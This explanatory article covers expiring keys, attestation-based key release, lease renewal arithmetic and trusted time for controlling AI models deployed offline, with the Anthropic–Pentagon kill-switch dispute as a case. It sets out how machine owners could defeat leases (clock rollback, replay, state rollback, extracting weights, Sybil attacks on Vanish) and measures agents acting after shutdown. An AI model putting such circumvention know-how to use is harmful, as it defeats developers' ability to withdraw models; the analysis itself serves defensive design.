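# Expiring decryption keys, lease renewal and trusted time for offline AI deployments

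## What is an expiring key, and why would a developer put one on a customer's machine?

An expiring key is a decryption key that stops working on a set date unless someone renews it. A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) can use one to keep some control over a model that runs on a customer's computers. The developer delivers the model in encrypted form, supplies a key for a limited period, and sends renewals for as long as it wants the customer to use the model. To withdraw the model, the developer stops sending renewals. The customer holds a *lease*, which is renewable permission to use the model for a limited time or amount of work. The signed message that grants or extends a lease is a *license*, and the developer's withdrawal of permission is *revocation*.

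Most commercial AI models stay in a data centre that the developer controls or rents. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can cut off a customer by closing an account. But some customers do not want their data to leave the building. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its 2026 reference architecture, a blueprint for running proprietary models on hardware that customers control, describes today's options as a compromise between access over the internet, which protects the developer's model, and freely downloadable models, which protect the customer's data. NVIDIA proposes to deliver the model encrypted and let it run only inside protected hardware on the customer's side, so that the developer does not have to expose its model or the customer its data.

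NVIDIA's stated purpose is to protect trade secrets and private data. A developer might also want to be able to withdraw a model, which requires additional mechanisms. For example, the customer might break the terms of use, or testers might find a dangerous capability months after delivery.

### Weights, encryption and protected memory

Training a model produces numbers called *weights*, which a computer combines with each input to calculate an output. The largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights by mid-2025, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the model's architecture can run the model without the developer's help.

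Developers can encrypt weights *at rest*, meaning while they are stored on a disk, so that a thief who takes the disk gets nothing useful without the key. Running the model, however, normally requires decrypted weights. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale of AI. So at some point the key and the readable weights must both be present in a machine that belongs to the customer. On an ordinary server, an administrator could copy them out of memory, and the key's expiry date would then make no difference.

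A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is meant to close this gap. It is a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware also switches off the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch a program run. For AI, the protection has to cover the graphics processor (GPU), where most of the arithmetic happens, as well as the main processor. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how NVIDIA's H100 chip does this. The GPU and a protected virtual machine on the main processor negotiate encryption keys, then exchange encrypted data through a buffer that the host computer can see. The GPU decrypts incoming data into a closed region that can take up about 90% of its memory.

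The developer, who may be far away, still needs evidence that the customer's machine is in this state. This evidence is called an *attestation*, a report signed by the hardware that states what software and settings the machine is running. As the machine starts, the hardware computes short fingerprints of the firmware, the operating system and the program, and signs them with a key derived from a secret built into the chip. If anyone alters the program, its fingerprint changes.

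A genuine report can still be out of date. A customer could record a good report on Monday, install altered software on Tuesday, and send Monday's report again. To prevent this, the checking party first sends a *nonce*, a random number used once, and accepts only a report that contains it. This exchange is easy over a network. An *air-gapped site* has no network connection to the outside, and data enters and leaves only by controlled transfer. The exchange is much more awkward there because each nonce and each report has to go through that transfer.

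### Key release in NVIDIA's reference architecture

*Key release* means handing over a decryption key only after an attestation report has passed checks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among several parties. The four that matter most here are these:

| Party | Controls | Must not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, their encryption, the conditions for releasing the key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
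| Enterprise data owner | Which data go in, who may use the service, what the logs keep | Readable weights or model keys |
| Platform operator | Physical machines, firmware updates, network, storage | Readable weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | The expected fingerprints and the checking rules | Administration of the host machines, by default |

On self-hosted hardware, the customer often both owns the data and operates the platform, so the party with the strongest interest in keeping the model also runs the machines.

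The procedure in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has twelve steps, and the first four are preparation. The model provider builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and writes the policy for releasing the key. The platform operator and the supplier of the protection software register reference values, the fingerprints expected from a machine that hasn't been tampered with. The operator then sets up the servers. In steps five and six, scheduling software picks an eligible server and starts the provider's software inside a protected virtual machine, which the hardware measures.

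The machine now holds encrypted weights but no key. In step seven, a component inside the virtual machine requests the key from a key broker service. An attestation agent obtains a fresh nonce and gathers evidence about the main processor, the GPU, the virtual machine, and the model-running software, including its policy settings and identity. In step nine, the broker checks the evidence against the reference values and the provider's policy. It refuses the request if the evidence is stale, if any firmware or software fingerprint is unexpected, if someone has disabled a security feature, or if the manufacturer has revoked the supporting certificates. If the checks pass, the broker sends the key over a secure channel into the protected virtual machine in step ten. The software reads the weights inside protected memory in step eleven and starts answering requests in step twelve.

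NVIDIA says the design does not protect against flaws in the model-running software, a corrupt or compromised administrator of the key-release service, physical attacks, or side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing or power use. The customer is also at risk, because the model provider could supply malicious software for the protected machine. NVIDIA suggests that the parties agree on signed software and permitted network paths, with outside audits or source review where the stakes are high.

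The twelve steps also include no way to withdraw the key, because all the checks come before it arrives. A provider that changes its mind can refuse the next request for the key, but a machine that already has the key in memory can go on answering until something makes it stop.

### Why an "off" command cannot do the job

A remote shutdown command fails against an owner who wants to keep the model, because the owner runs the network and can discard the command before it reaches the TEE. The developer can sign the command so that the software in the TEE can verify it is genuine, but this only helps if the command arrives. The software cannot distinguish a blocked command from one that was never sent.

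NVIDIA acknowledges that the platform operator can cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues note that the threat model for protected GPUs excludes availability. That exclusion is reasonable for secrecy, since an unplugged machine leaks nothing. But an off command depends on availability, which neither design guarantees.

The developer can instead make the software stop by default and run only while it has a current permission. An owner who blocks the developer's messages then also blocks the renewals, which causes the shutdown they were trying to avoid. The regular exchange in which the machine reports to the license issuer and can receive a renewal is called a *heartbeat*.

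Stopping by default harms honest customers when their connection fails, because the machine cannot distinguish a broken cable from a refusal to renew. A hospital that lost its connection would lose its model just as surely as a customer whom the developer had cut off. The hospital wants a long *outage tolerance*, the longest loss of contact that a deployment is guaranteed to survive without stopping, while the developer wants a short *revocation delay*, the longest time a model can keep running after the developer decides to stop renewing. Longer leases lengthen both, as does a *grace period*, extra time for which the model keeps running after the lease has ended without renewal. Better cryptography cannot remove this conflict, which is worst at air-gapped sites, where even routine contact is slow.

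### Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, shows what it means to have no such mechanism and why a customer might insist on not having one.

The Department had used versions of Claude built for national security work since March 2025, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It later demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions, and in early March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in two federal courts on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

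Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, states as part of the company's defence that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" for a model inside a secure government network. Its staff cannot log in to change or disable the model, or see how the Department uses it. The company can influence a model only before deployment, and the government tests each one before using it.

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* of 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The limits on use were purely contractual. A monitoring tool on the government version recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not intervene.

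In lease terms, the revocation delay had no upper limit. If Anthropic had decided to withdraw Claude from those networks, it could have demanded removal, gone to court, or declined to supply the next version, but the installed copy would have kept working in the meantime. Hegseth later ordered the removal, and the Department gave its own staff up to 180 days to carry it out.

The Pentagon had the opposite fear. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum behind the designation, warned that Anthropic might try to disable the model or change its behaviour during "ongoing warfighting operations". An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in a December 2025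 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection to the operation, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to stop it.

The worry still applies to a supplier acting in good faith. A commander who plans around a model has to know that it will work tomorrow, and would not want a supplier with firm views on acceptable uses to be able to turn it off, however sincere those views are. Michael called this an "operational veto". In a later declaration he listed ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. Anthropic replied that any of its engineers with security clearance would have only the access the Department gave them, under the Department's supervision.

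Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, by two votes to one, on a parallel designation under a different and broader law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. On the missing kill switch, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Department cannot make do with models "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate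 subversion and deceit, neither of which a contractor commits by openly enforcing its terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its lawyers complained that the Department had moved from alleging remote shutdown to a "true concern" about changes made before each release (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

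An expiring key would have changed this argument, probably to Anthropic's disadvantage, because the company could no longer have told a court that it had no means of stopping a deployed model. The majority held that the law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive, and a supplier that can let a key lapse looks closer to that description than one with no access at all. A partial reply is that if refusing renewal is the developer's only control, it cannot stop the model in the middle of a lease, so the customer knows in advance a date until which the key will work. That is much better than a switch someone can throw at any moment, though the date may still fall in the middle of a war.

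### The threat model

A *threat model* is a description of what an opponent can do and what the defence relies on. For an expiring key, the opponent is the owner of the machine, who wants to keep using the model after the developer stops renewing the key. The owner controls the power, the network, the operating system and the clock outside the protected hardware, and can copy and restore anything on the disks.

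Each of these powers suggests an attack on a lease:

- With control of the clock, the owner can attempt *clock rollback*, setting the time back so that an expired lease looks valid. The defence is *trusted time*, a measure of time that the owner cannot set back, slow down or freeze unnoticed.
- With control of the network, he can attempt a *replay attack*, presenting an old but genuine message as if it were new.
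- With control of storage, he can attempt *state rollback*, restoring an old saved copy of the machine's memory or disk so that no trace remains of what has happened since.

The defence relies on the owner being unable to read or change memory inside the TEE, and on the chip measuring software correctly and keeping its signing key secret. It also relies on the people who run the key-release service being honest and competent.

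The lease works only while the hardware's protections hold. An owner who extracts the weights, or the key to them, can run the model on any suitable computer with software that never checks for a license. An owner who obtains a chip's signing secret can forge an attestation report and have the key sent to an unprotected machine. The developer can't disable the copy afterwards by refusing renewal, because the copy no longer needs it.

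The protection that Gu and colleagues studied leaves data unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, behind access controls, because its threat model assumes that opening the chip package and probing the connections inside is highly impractical. That assumption is easier to accept in a guarded cloud data centre than in a customer's laboratory, where the owner can work on the chip undisturbed for months. For weights that must withstand theft by states, the research organisation RAND recommends a TEE with protection against physical attack, in guidance cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. NVIDIA lists this protection among the things its architecture does not provide.

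## Why can encryption alone not make a key stop working on a date?

A developer cannot build an expiry date into an ordinary key, however strong the cipher. If that were possible, much of the protected hardware on the customer's side would be unnecessary.

### The copying argument

A key is a string of bits, so anyone who can read it can copy it, and the copy works as well as the original. Decryption is a fixed calculation that takes the encrypted file and the key and produces the readable file. The date is not an input, so a key that decrypts a file of model weights on 1 March will produce the same weights from that file ten years later, on any computer that can do the arithmetic.

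Making the date a third input to the calculation does not enforce the deadline, because whoever runs the calculation supplies the inputs and can keep entering a date that still works, such as 1 March. If the program instead needs a fresh code that the developer broadcasts every day, the owner can record one day's code and enter it again. Hiding the check inside a scrambled program does not help either, because the owner can copy the program along with a set of inputs that worked.

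Cryptographers accept this argument. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls it "classically impossible" to lend a key and reliably take it back, because the borrower can always keep a copy. "Classically" means without quantum physics, which changes the answer somewhat. *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption* (Xu and Takeuchi, 2026) points out that the lender also can't find out whether a copy exists.

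A key expires only if a component outside the user's control holds it and, on the date, either refuses to use it or deletes it. In an offline AI deployment, that component is the TEE. Deletion is safer than refusal, because a bug, a changed setting or a false clock can bring a key that still exists back into use. Deletion prevents this, provided nobody has kept another copy.

Re-encrypting the weights under a new key does not stop the old key from working. Suppose a customer has file 1, which key 1 opens. The developer encrypts the same weights under key 2, sends file 2, and declares key 1 obsolete. The customer can still use key 1 to decrypt the weights in file 1. Destroying either the file or the key would prevent this, but the customer controls the disks and can keep file 1 indefinitely, so ending access depends on destroying key 1. A new key does protect material that the customer has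 never been able to open, such as the next version of the model.

### What expiry means in cloud key services

Cloud key-management services store customers' keys on the provider's hardware and encrypt or decrypt data on request. They can enforce an expiry date because the user never holds the key and the provider runs the clock. Two of the largest services treat that date very differently.

In Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service, each key can have an expiry date. After that date the service rejects requests to encrypt or sign, but it still allows decrypting data, unwrapping (decrypting another key), verifying signatures, and releasing the key. Microsoft says it allows these operations because customers may need to recover data they encrypted while the key was valid. As a result, HashiCorp's *Effect on Vault Auto unseal* explains, Vault, a program that stores passwords and other secrets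 and can use an Azure key to unlock itself, still unlocks after the key version has expired.

The exemption for release is a problem for AI developers because it covers key release to a TEE. If a developer stores a model's key in Azure and only sets an expiry date, the service will still release the key after that date to any machine that meets the release policy. The expiry date does not prevent decryption. To stop the release, somebody has to disable the key through a separate setting.

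A customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS) can generate a key elsewhere, import it into the AWS service and set an expiry date up to 365 days ahead. According to AWS's *Step 4*, the part of its manual on importing keys, the service deletes the imported key on that date, and every later request to use it fails. AWS cannot recover the key, but the customer can import the original again, with a new date or none. AWS's *Delete imported key material* therefore recommends deletion to stop use of a key "quickly, but temporarily". Keys that AWS generates itself cannot have an expiry date.

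This is close to a workable lease. The developer would keep the original key, AWS would hold a copy and delete it on schedule, and each new import would renew the lease. This works because the customer controls neither AWS's servers nor its clock, so it does not help at a site that cannot reach AWS.

Even so, deletion may have no effect for a long time. AWS services usually encrypt data with a *data key*, and use the main key in the key-management service only to encrypt the data key. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a running server. When the disk is attached, the server's hardware obtains the decrypted data key and keeps it. If the main key then expires, the disk keeps working until someone detaches it and tries to attach it again. AWS warns customers who are trying to work out which keys they still need that a disk in continuous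 use can run for months without another call to the key service. Similarly, a model whose key is already in protected memory can keep running after the main key expires, so the software inside the TEE has to enforce the date too.

### Locks that open on a date

Cryptographers can prevent anyone from opening a file *before* a certain moment, which is the opposite of making a key expire. *Timelock Encryption* (Melissaris and Romailler, 2025) compares two popular approaches, one based on puzzles and the other on an authority that releases keys.

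The puzzle approach comes from Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*. Their aim was a calculation that takes a known amount of time and that extra computers cannot speed up. The sender proceeds as follows:

1. Choose two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and multiply them to get *n*.
2. Estimate *S*, the number of times per second that the recipient's computer can square a number and take the remainder after division by *n*. For a delay of *T* seconds, set *t* = *T* × *S*.
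3. Encrypt the message with an ordinary random key *K*.
4. Pick a starting number *a*, calculate *b* = *a*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, and publish *K* + *b* (mod *n*) with *n*, *a*, *t* and the encrypted message.

To recover *K*, the recipient has to find *b* and subtract it. The only practical method known is to start with *a* and square it *t* times, and each squaring needs the result of the one before. The sender, who knows *p* and *q*, can compute *b* faster by replacing the huge exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), a number that has no more digits than *n*.

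With toy numbers *n* = 11 × 23 = 253, *a* = 2 and *t* = 10, the recipient starts with 2 and squares ten times modulo 253, getting 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The sender reduces the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 modulo (11 − 1)(23 − 1) = 220 to get 144, then calculates 2^144 mod 253, which is also 71. The shortcut saves almost all the work when *t* is in the trillions, though it saves none in this small example.

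A puzzle takes a set amount of computing work to solve, so its opening date is an estimate. A faster chip will solve it early, and a recipient who leaves a ten-year puzzle untouched for five years will still need about ten more. But once somebody has found *K*, it is an ordinary key that anyone can copy and use indefinitely. People do solve these puzzles. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest congratulated the solvers of one called LCS35.

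The authority approach gives a more exact date. Rivest and his co-authors proposed agents who each publish a secret at regular intervals, such as every hour. A sender can lock a message so that it opens with the secret due at a chosen hour. They also suggested linking the secrets so that anyone with the latest one can calculate all the earlier ones, and the agents don't need to store an archive. A message that opens at noon on Monday can therefore be opened at any time after that. This design doesn't suit a lease, which requires old secrets to disappear, because it makes them easier to obtain as time passes.

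A modern version runs on drand, a public service that produces random numbers at fixed intervals, called rounds. Each round has a number, which the computers in the network jointly sign at a scheduled time. drand's *Timelock Encryption* explains that the signature also works as a decryption key. A sender can encrypt a file to a future round without contacting the network, because they can work out the matching public key from the round number. No single member can produce the signature early, though enough dishonest members acting together could. The drand network that offers this service started with 18 organisations running 22 machines.

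A developer could use drand to set the start of a license. It could deliver next year's model now and let the key become available on 1 January. But drand cannot set the end, because the signature that unlocks the model stays public once the network publishes it. Withdrawing it would mean finding every copy, including those that nobody knows about. If the organisations behind drand shut the network down, they plan to delete their signing keys. Files locked to later dates would then stay locked, but files whose date had passed could still be opened.

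### Trusting someone to delete

*The Ephemerizer* (Perlman, 2005) describes a system in which users never receive the decryption keys. People back up data to avoid losing it early, but the backups make it hard to destroy later. Encrypting the data and deleting the key does not solve this, because the key needs backups too. Radia Perlman, then at Sun Microsystems, proposed a specialised server, the *ephemerizer*, that creates keys, makes them available for encryption, helps with decryption, and destroys each key on schedule. Her "blind decryption" method lets the server help decrypt data without learning what it is.

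The number of keys is manageable because everything that expires on the same day can share one. One key per day for 30 years comes to about 10,000 keys (Perlman, 2015, *Reliable Expiration of Data*). A storage system encrypts its own master keys with the ephemerizer's public key for the relevant expiry date, and contacts the ephemerizer only when it has to recover from a backup. *File System Design with Assured Delete*, Perlman's follow-up to the original design, also covers files that a user deletes without having set a date in advance, which is closer to revocation.

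This enforces "not after" as long as the server deletes its keys. *Vanish* (Geambasu et al., 2009) argues that such a service might not be trustworthy, and that people might avoid it even if it was. It mentions Hushmail, an encrypted email company that had been giving the US government readable copies of its users' messages. The paper's goal was to make data expire without a trusted company, special hardware or any deliberate act of deletion.

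Vanish encrypts a message with a random key, splits the key into shares, and scatters them across a *distributed hash table*, a storage network spread over many people's computers. The main version used the file-sharing program Vuze's network, which had more than a million computers and dropped stored items after eight hours. If the key was split into 50 shares and any 45 could rebuild it, the message would become unreadable once six were lost. A user who wanted more time could split the key again and store new shares before the old ones disappeared, which amounts to renewing a lease.

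In tests on the live network in January 2009, about 1% of unsplit keys vanished early and about 5% survived long after the deadline. Splitting the key into 50 shares and requiring 90% of them to rebuild it brought both failure rates below 0.1%. Requiring 99 shares out of 100 made messages unreadable after about four hours, because the key could not be rebuilt once two shares were lost.

Two other groups of researchers soon found, independently, that they could copy the shares before they expired. Their joint paper, *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010), describes a *Sybil attack*, in which one attacker joins a network under many identities. Vuze computers copied their stored items to new neighbours when they joined, and repeated the copying about every 30 minutes to guard against loss. An attacker's machine could therefore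 collect nearly everything at one position in three minutes and then move to another, so each fake participant could visit 160 positions over the eight-hour life of a message.

Wolchok and colleagues recovered keys for more than 99% of Vanish messages. The Vanish team had foreseen this kind of attack but estimated its cost at about $860,000 a year. Wolchok's team could do it for $5,900, and the simpler of its two programs added only 268 lines of code to the public Vuze software.

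The University of Washington team acknowledged the problem, worked with Vuze to limit copying and fake identities, and released a version that divided keys between two networks. The attackers doubted that such measures would make a public network safe enough. They noted that a privately run network would keep strangers out but would reintroduce a trusted third party, which Vanish was designed to avoid.

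Better storage would not have made either system suitable for leasing a model. Both protect people who want their data to disappear before someone comes looking for it. Geambasu and colleagues state that Vanish cannot stop a user who keeps the readable text. A customer who wants to keep a model can likewise open the file once before the deadline and save the result, without having to attack a network of a million computers.

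### Keys that a borrower can provably give back

One premise of the copying argument fails for quantum states, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. *Secure key leasing* uses this fact. A lender encodes a key in a quantum state, lends it out, later asks for it back, and can check that the borrower has given it up.

In the type of scheme that Xu and Takeuchi build on, the leased key has many pieces. For each piece, the lender generates two ordinary decryption keys, A and B. Some pieces contain only one key. The others contain both in *superposition*, a quantum combination joined by a hidden plus or minus sign. The borrower cannot tell the two kinds of piece apart. Anyone who sends a message encrypts each bit twice, once for A and once for B. Both keys in a superposition therefore give the same answer, so the borrower can decrypt without disturbing the superposition.

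To return the key, the borrower measures every piece in a way that reveals the hidden signs and erases A and B. The results are ordinary numbers, which the borrower sends to the lender as proof. The lender knows which pieces had signs and checks those. A borrower who cheated by reading A or B would have destroyed the sign and would have only an even chance of guessing it. With 100 such pieces, the chance of guessing every sign correctly is one in 2^100.

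Kitagawa and colleagues trace the idea to work on leasing software in 2021. Two groups independently extended it to cryptographic keys in 2023, one of them with a method that works for any public-key encryption. In these schemes, the lender needed quantum equipment. *Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor* (Chardouvelis and colleagues, 2023) moved all the quantum work to the borrower, so the lender needs only an ordinary computer and network. *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (2024) extended leasing to digital signatures and other functions, but its lender needs quantum equipment.

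In October 2025 Kitagawa and colleagues combined the ordinary lender with the wider range of functions. Takeuchi and Xu reached a similar result at the same time in *Computational Certified Deletion Property of Magic Square Game* (2025), but their proof rests on an additional conjecture. Other work, including *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025), deals with borrowers who pool their leased keys to copy them.

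All these schemes assumed hardware that makes no errors. In July 2026 Xu and Takeuchi published the first scheme that tolerates some noise. It lets the lender accept a proof with a limited share of wrong answers. But if the sender repeats the same bit across all the pieces and the lender allows one wrong answer, a borrower can return every piece but one, pass the check, and read all future messages with the last piece. Xu and Takeuchi avoid this with a more carefully chosen error-correcting code, and work out how much noise a given code can allow before the lease becomes insecure.

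None of this gives a key an expiry date. The borrower has to perform the return, and a borrower who refuses keeps a working key. The security definition that Kitagawa and colleagues use covers the borrower's ability to decrypt only after the lender has accepted a proof of return. If no valid proof arrives, the lender knows that the key is still out there but cannot disable it.

The definition also applies only to messages encrypted after the borrower returns the key, so it doesn't cover files the borrower opened earlier. A leased key therefore can't protect a model's weights, because the customer could decrypt them on the first day, save them, and later return the key with a valid proof. To prevent that, the developer would have to lease the model itself as quantum software, and the customer would need a quantum computer that could run it.

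A developer that leased out a quantum key would at least have evidence of its return, which no ordinary key can provide. The developer could write a return date into the contract and hold a large deposit until the proof arrived. The deposit, rather than the key itself, would then give the customer some reason to meet the date.

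## How is a lease renewed, and how quickly does refusing renewal take effect?

A developer that wants to withdraw a model has to wait until the last license it signed expires. The wait depends on the length of the lease, the time between renewals and the grace period. These settings also determine how long an honest customer can be out of contact before losing access to the model.

Leases were first used in computing between machines that trusted each other. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, used them to speed up shared file storage. A workstation can save time by keeping its own copy of a file, but the copy goes out of date when somebody changes the original. The server therefore promises not to change the file without the workstation's approval for a fixed term, such as ten seconds. If the server cannot reach the workstation, it waits for the term to end and then makes the change,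 so a crashed workstation cannot block the change forever.

For files that many workstations share, the server regularly sends all of them a lease extension. To change such a file, the server leaves it out of the next extension and waits for the current lease to expire. A developer that withholds a renewal does much the same thing.

In their tests, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of what it was without leases. The server's total load was then within 5% of what it would have been with leases that never expired, so longer leases could reduce it only slightly further. Renewing a model's lease over a network also takes only a few small messages, so the reason to choose a long lease is unreliable connections rather than renewal traffic.

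Gray and Cheriton assumed honest machines with reliable clocks, but warned that a workstation with a slow clock might accidentally keep using an expired lease. The owner of a leased model might slow the clock on purpose, so the design needs a TEE and trusted time.

### The renewal exchange

A renewal can reuse the nonce and attestation steps from NVIDIA's key-release procedure, with a signed license in place of the key:

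1. The software in the TEE picks a nonce, notes the reading on its timer, and sends the issuer a renewal request.
2. The issuer replies with a nonce of its own.
3. The machine returns an attestation report that contains the issuer's nonce.
4. The issuer checks the report, and checks that the developer still wants this customer to have the model. If so, it signs a license that contains the machine's nonce and a duration, such as 24 hours.
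5. The software verifies the signature and the nonce, then moves its deadline to 24 hours after the timer reading from step 1.

The machine's own nonce is an addition to the key-release procedure, and shows that the license is not an old one replayed.

Repeating the attestation matters because the first report goes out of date. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, points out that attestation proves what code a machine loaded but doesn't prove that the machine is still authorised to run it. A new report at each renewal also lets the issuer refuse a machine whose firmware has a newly discovered flaw.

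The license gives a duration rather than an end date because, as Gray and Cheriton noted, the machines then do not have to agree on the time, as long as their clocks run at nearly the right speed.

Counting the 24 hours from the request also stops the owner from gaining time by delaying the reply. If the count began when the license arrived, an owner could hold the license back for a week and still get the full 24 hours. But slow delivery uses up the lease. A reply that takes three hours leaves 21 hours of use, and a courier to an air-gapped site could take days, longer than the lease itself.

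Each renewal replaces the old deadline rather than adding time to it. If each renewal added 24 hours, a machine that renewed every six hours would gain three spare days every day. After a month, the customer could disconnect it and run the model for another three months.

The machine renews well before the lease ends, so one failed attempt does no harm. After a failure it tries again every few minutes, with a small random delay so that thousands of machines do not all contact the issuer at once when it recovers from an outage. If the lease ends without a renewal, the grace period starts and the machine keeps trying. If it still has not renewed when the grace period ends, the model has to stop.

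### The basic trade-off

Let *L* be the length of the lease, *R* the time between renewals and *G* the grace period. Assume for now that messages arrive instantly and the machine's timer is accurate.

The worst moment for the developer to change its mind is just after signing a license. It cannot recall the license, which lasts for *L*, and the grace period adds *G*. The worst moment for the customer's connection to fail is just before a renewal. The current license is then already *R* old and has *L* − *R* left, followed by the grace period. Therefore:

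- revocation delay = *L* + *G*
- outage tolerance = *L* − *R* + *G*

The delay is always longer than the tolerance, by exactly *R*.

Suppose the lease (*L*) lasts 24 hours, the customer's system requests renewal every 6 hours (*R*), and the grace period (*G*) is 48 hours. The issuer signs a license at noon on Monday, and a minute later the developer decides to withdraw the model. The issuer refuses the next request at 6 p.m., but the lease lasts until noon on Tuesday and the grace period until noon on Thursday, so the revocation delay is 72 hours. If the developer doesn't withdraw the model but the customer's cable breaks just before 6 p.m. on Monday, the model also runs until noon on Thursday, 66 hours after losing contact.

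These formulas depend only on the sum of *L* and *G*, so a 72-hour lease with no grace period gives the same two results as a 24-hour lease with a 48-hour grace period. The grace period is still useful because the software can behave differently during it, for example by warning staff or refusing new users.

Renewing more often narrows the gap between the longest outage a customer can safely withstand and the longest a developer may wait for the machine to stop. With hourly renewals, the same customer could go 71 hours without contact, and the developer would still wait at most 72. But no design can make that maximum wait shorter than the outage the machine is built to withstand. The machine cannot distinguish an accidental loss of contact from a deliberate one, so if it can run for 66 hours without contact, it will also run for 66 hours after its owner disconnects it from a developer that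 wants it to stop.

If the customer cooperates, a signed refusal can stop the model sooner. The software could skip the grace period on receiving the refusal, and the model in the example would then stop on Tuesday. An owner who wants the other two days can unplug the cable before the refusal arrives, so the worst case is still 72 hours.

The tolerance also depends on frequent retries. If the machine in the example retried only every six hours, its last attempt would be at 6 a.m. on Thursday, six hours before the deadline. A connection restored at 6:01 would come too late, so the guaranteed tolerance would be 60 hours. Retrying every ten minutes brings it back to almost 66 hours.

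Conventional software leases involve the same trade-off. *Support offline usage*, by the software licensing company 10Duke, suggests a lease of about 30 days for people who work mostly offline, renewed every time they connect. They can then work offline for about a month, but if the vendor withdraws someone's permission the day after they connect, that person can also keep using the software for about a month by staying offline. *Raytime* (Amsüss, 2024), a draft internet standard for devices in remote places, gives the example of an access token that lasts a week. The token stays valid through a day-long outage of the system that issues tokens, but a user who loses permission can keep using it for several days.

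Deochake studied groups of AI agents that carry out tasks for a parent agent. An agent can use its credentials only with a recent heartbeat signed by its parent. If the parent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and services accept heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, an agent can continue for at most 40 seconds after the parent stops, as long as their clocks agree. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds in one test with these settings, and 70 seconds when the clock of the service checking the heartbeats ran 30 seconds behind.

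Agents can do a lot in such a short time. In a test with faster settings, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini used their tools 48 more times in the 11.9 seconds after Deochake shut down the parent. With ordinary one-hour access tokens, they used their tools 175 times in under 45 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. Deochake also notes that these delays start at shutdown, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem.

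Short leases can stop honest users by mistake. Deochake simulated 100 agents on a network that lost 10% of heartbeats. When services accepted heartbeats up to ten seconds old, they wrongly refused 1.11% of attempts. Accepting heartbeats up to 30 seconds old cut this to 0.15%, but lengthened the delay before an agent could be cut off. Sending each heartbeat by two separate routes cut it to 0.01% without lengthening the delay. A developer can likewise give customers a second network link or a backup issuer, which makes outages rarer but does not change how long the machine can keep running during one.

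Deochake also suggests generating heartbeats in advance for planned disconnections, which has the same effect as a longer lease. A customer who holds a week of future licenses can run the model for a week, unless a message cancelling the licenses gets through.

### The two-clock design

*Two-Clock Fail-Closed Entitlement Engine* (Assuncao, July 2026) proposes a way around this trade-off. Assuncao objects that a stored license which keeps an honest customer running through the vendor's outage also keeps a revoked customer running, often for days. The design therefore uses two clocks. One, on the vendor's server, measures the customer's grace period and restarts with each heartbeat. The other limits the token on the customer's machine to 24 hours, and the signing software will not issue a longer one. A list of cancelled tokens covers machines that are online. A revoked customer can therefore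 run for at most one token lifetime, however long the grace period is.

The design does limit revocation delay to 24 hours, but it reduces outage tolerance by as much as it reduces the delay. A machine that has lost contact stops when its token expires, because the grace period exists only on the server. With *L* = 24, *R* = 6 and *G* = 0, the formulas give a revocation delay of 24 hours and an outage tolerance of 18 hours, each 48 hours shorter than the 72 and 66 in the earlier example.

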